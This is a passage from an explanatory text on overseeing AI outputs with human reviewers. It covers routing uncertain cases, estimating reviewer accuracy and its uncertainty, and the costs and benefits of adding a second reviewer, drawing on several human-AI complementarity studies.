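The results in the table are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers didn't use separate data to set the confidence threshold. The experiment behind the 91.3% was also open to people who had taken part before, and practice improved accuracy. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual reviewers working unassisted were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing them the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An overseer who still used the first-round scores would have underrated these reviewers and given them help they no longer needed.

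### When routing makes things worse

Whether routing helps depends on how accurate reviewers are on the cases they receive, which an ordinary test may not measure. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 800 cases and on 65% of another 200, about which it is uncertain. Its overall accuracy is 85%. If the overseer sends the 200 uncertain cases to a reviewer who is 80% accurate overall, the overseer expects the combined accuracy to rise to 88%. But if the reviewer also finds those cases hard and is right on only 60% of them, the combined accuracy falls to 84%.

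An overseer can also underestimate a good reviewer. Someone who is right on 80% of the uncertain cases will score six or lower on a ten-item test about 12% of the time. An overseer who treated that score as the reviewer's true accuracy would leave those cases to the AI and lose the three-point gain.

Later research by teams that included Jain shows that the DeepMind result does not hold for every task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online reviewers on knowledge questions, long texts and the detection of deception. They set the routing thresholds on separate data. On 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the reviewers' majority answer 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. The combination got about four more items right than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from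 chance.

One reason is that people also struggled with the cases on which the AI was least confident. In a set of these cases, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people without assistance 28.4%. Sending all of them to people would have lowered accuracy, whereas in the DeepMind study, sending the AI's least confident cases to people raised accuracy. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

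*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks closer to the oversight of AI agents, such as recognising unsafe plans and sabotage. Three people judged each of its 3,957 items, with 416 people taking part in all. The majority was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items the majority was right and Claude Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect router between the two would have reached 78.0%.

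The routers the researchers tested fell far short of that. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the people or only the AI, whichever was better. This was true even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results. The people had useful knowledge, but the routers failed to identify when to use it.

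Reviewers' overall accuracy can also rise while their ability to correct the AI falls. In one condition of the study, Gemini divided each task into parts and suggested answers, which the reviewers could edit. Their overall accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help, but on the items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance had improved the reviewers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

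When several reviewers are available, the overseer must also decide which of them gets the case. Some results on medical images suggest that choosing well matters more when the reviewers differ more. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by their average accuracy over different divisions of work between an AI and pathologists. With two pathologists who were 88% and 91% accurate, a method that chose a particular one scored 83.0%, and a method that chose at random scored 82.9%. With the addition of a third pathologist who was 99% accurate, the scores were 87.9% and 85.7%. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the choice of pathologist may not account for all of the 2.2-point difference.

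### Carrying the range into the decision

An overseer often has to act before the estimates are good. The easiest precaution is to repeat the calculation with both ends of the interval instead of using only the best estimate. If a reviewer misses one of ten seeded flaws, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. With an approval rate of 88.5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 93%. The full range is somewhat wider, because the approval rate and false-alarm rate are also estimates.

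If the AI's job requires 85% accuracy, the overseer can go ahead despite the uncertainty, but if it requires 90%, the test of the reviewer has not shown whether the AI is good enough. The calculation takes a few minutes, but an overseer who always acts on the worse end of the range will hold back some systems that are good enough and pay for unnecessary review.

### Testing further where the decision could change

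Testing a reviewer on more known-answer items is worthwhile only if the results could change what the overseer does. Suppose an AI is right on 65% of its uncertain cases, and a reviewer gets seven out of ten such cases right. Starting from a uniform prior, the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 67%, so sending the cases to the reviewer looks slightly better than relying on the AI, but there is a 43% chance that the reviewer is less accurate than the AI.

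Testing the reviewer on 20 more of these cases, and then choosing whichever looks better, would raise the expected accuracy on future uncertain cases by about 3.5 points. That is about seven more correct verdicts if 200 such cases remain, but fewer than two if only 50 remain. The test requires someone to establish 20 correct answers, and it takes the reviewer's time.

If the reviewer had scored ten out of ten, 20 more items would give the overseer a more precise estimate of their accuracy, but would have only about a 0.2% chance of reversing the decision about who gets the cases. Those items would be more useful for testing a colleague whose score is close to the AI's.

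### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer reduces the damage from a wrong estimate but doesn't correct the estimate itself. In the earlier example, the AI is 90% accurate, and the reviewer has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, this reviewer approves 885, of which 30 are flawed. If an equally skilled colleague who makes independent mistakes rechecks the approvals, they will catch 21 of the 30. The pair's miss rate is then 9%, slightly lower than the 10% the overseer wrongly estimated for the first reviewer alone.

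Adding a second reviewer takes 885 extra reviews, or about 42 for each additional flaw caught, and raises the number of sound outputs rejected from 45 to about 88. An overseer who overrates both reviewers will underestimate the benefit. If they believe the miss rate is 10%, they will expect the second reviewer to catch only about 7 flaws instead of 21.

Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. If half of the flaws each reviewer misses are ones that nobody would notice, the pair misses about 18 flaws instead of 9. A second reviewer therefore helps more if they make different mistakes from the first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the correlation in errors was 0.41 between people and an AI model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. An overseer who already uses one AI judge may learn more from adding a person than from adding a second AI.

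Rechecking only the riskiest approvals takes much less work. If the 100 riskiest approvals contain 20 of the 30 missed flaws, as in the earlier audit example, the second reviewer will catch about 14 of them, or about one for every seven reviews. The other 10 flaws are not rechecked, and even 100 extra reviews can do harm if they push the second reviewer past their capacity.
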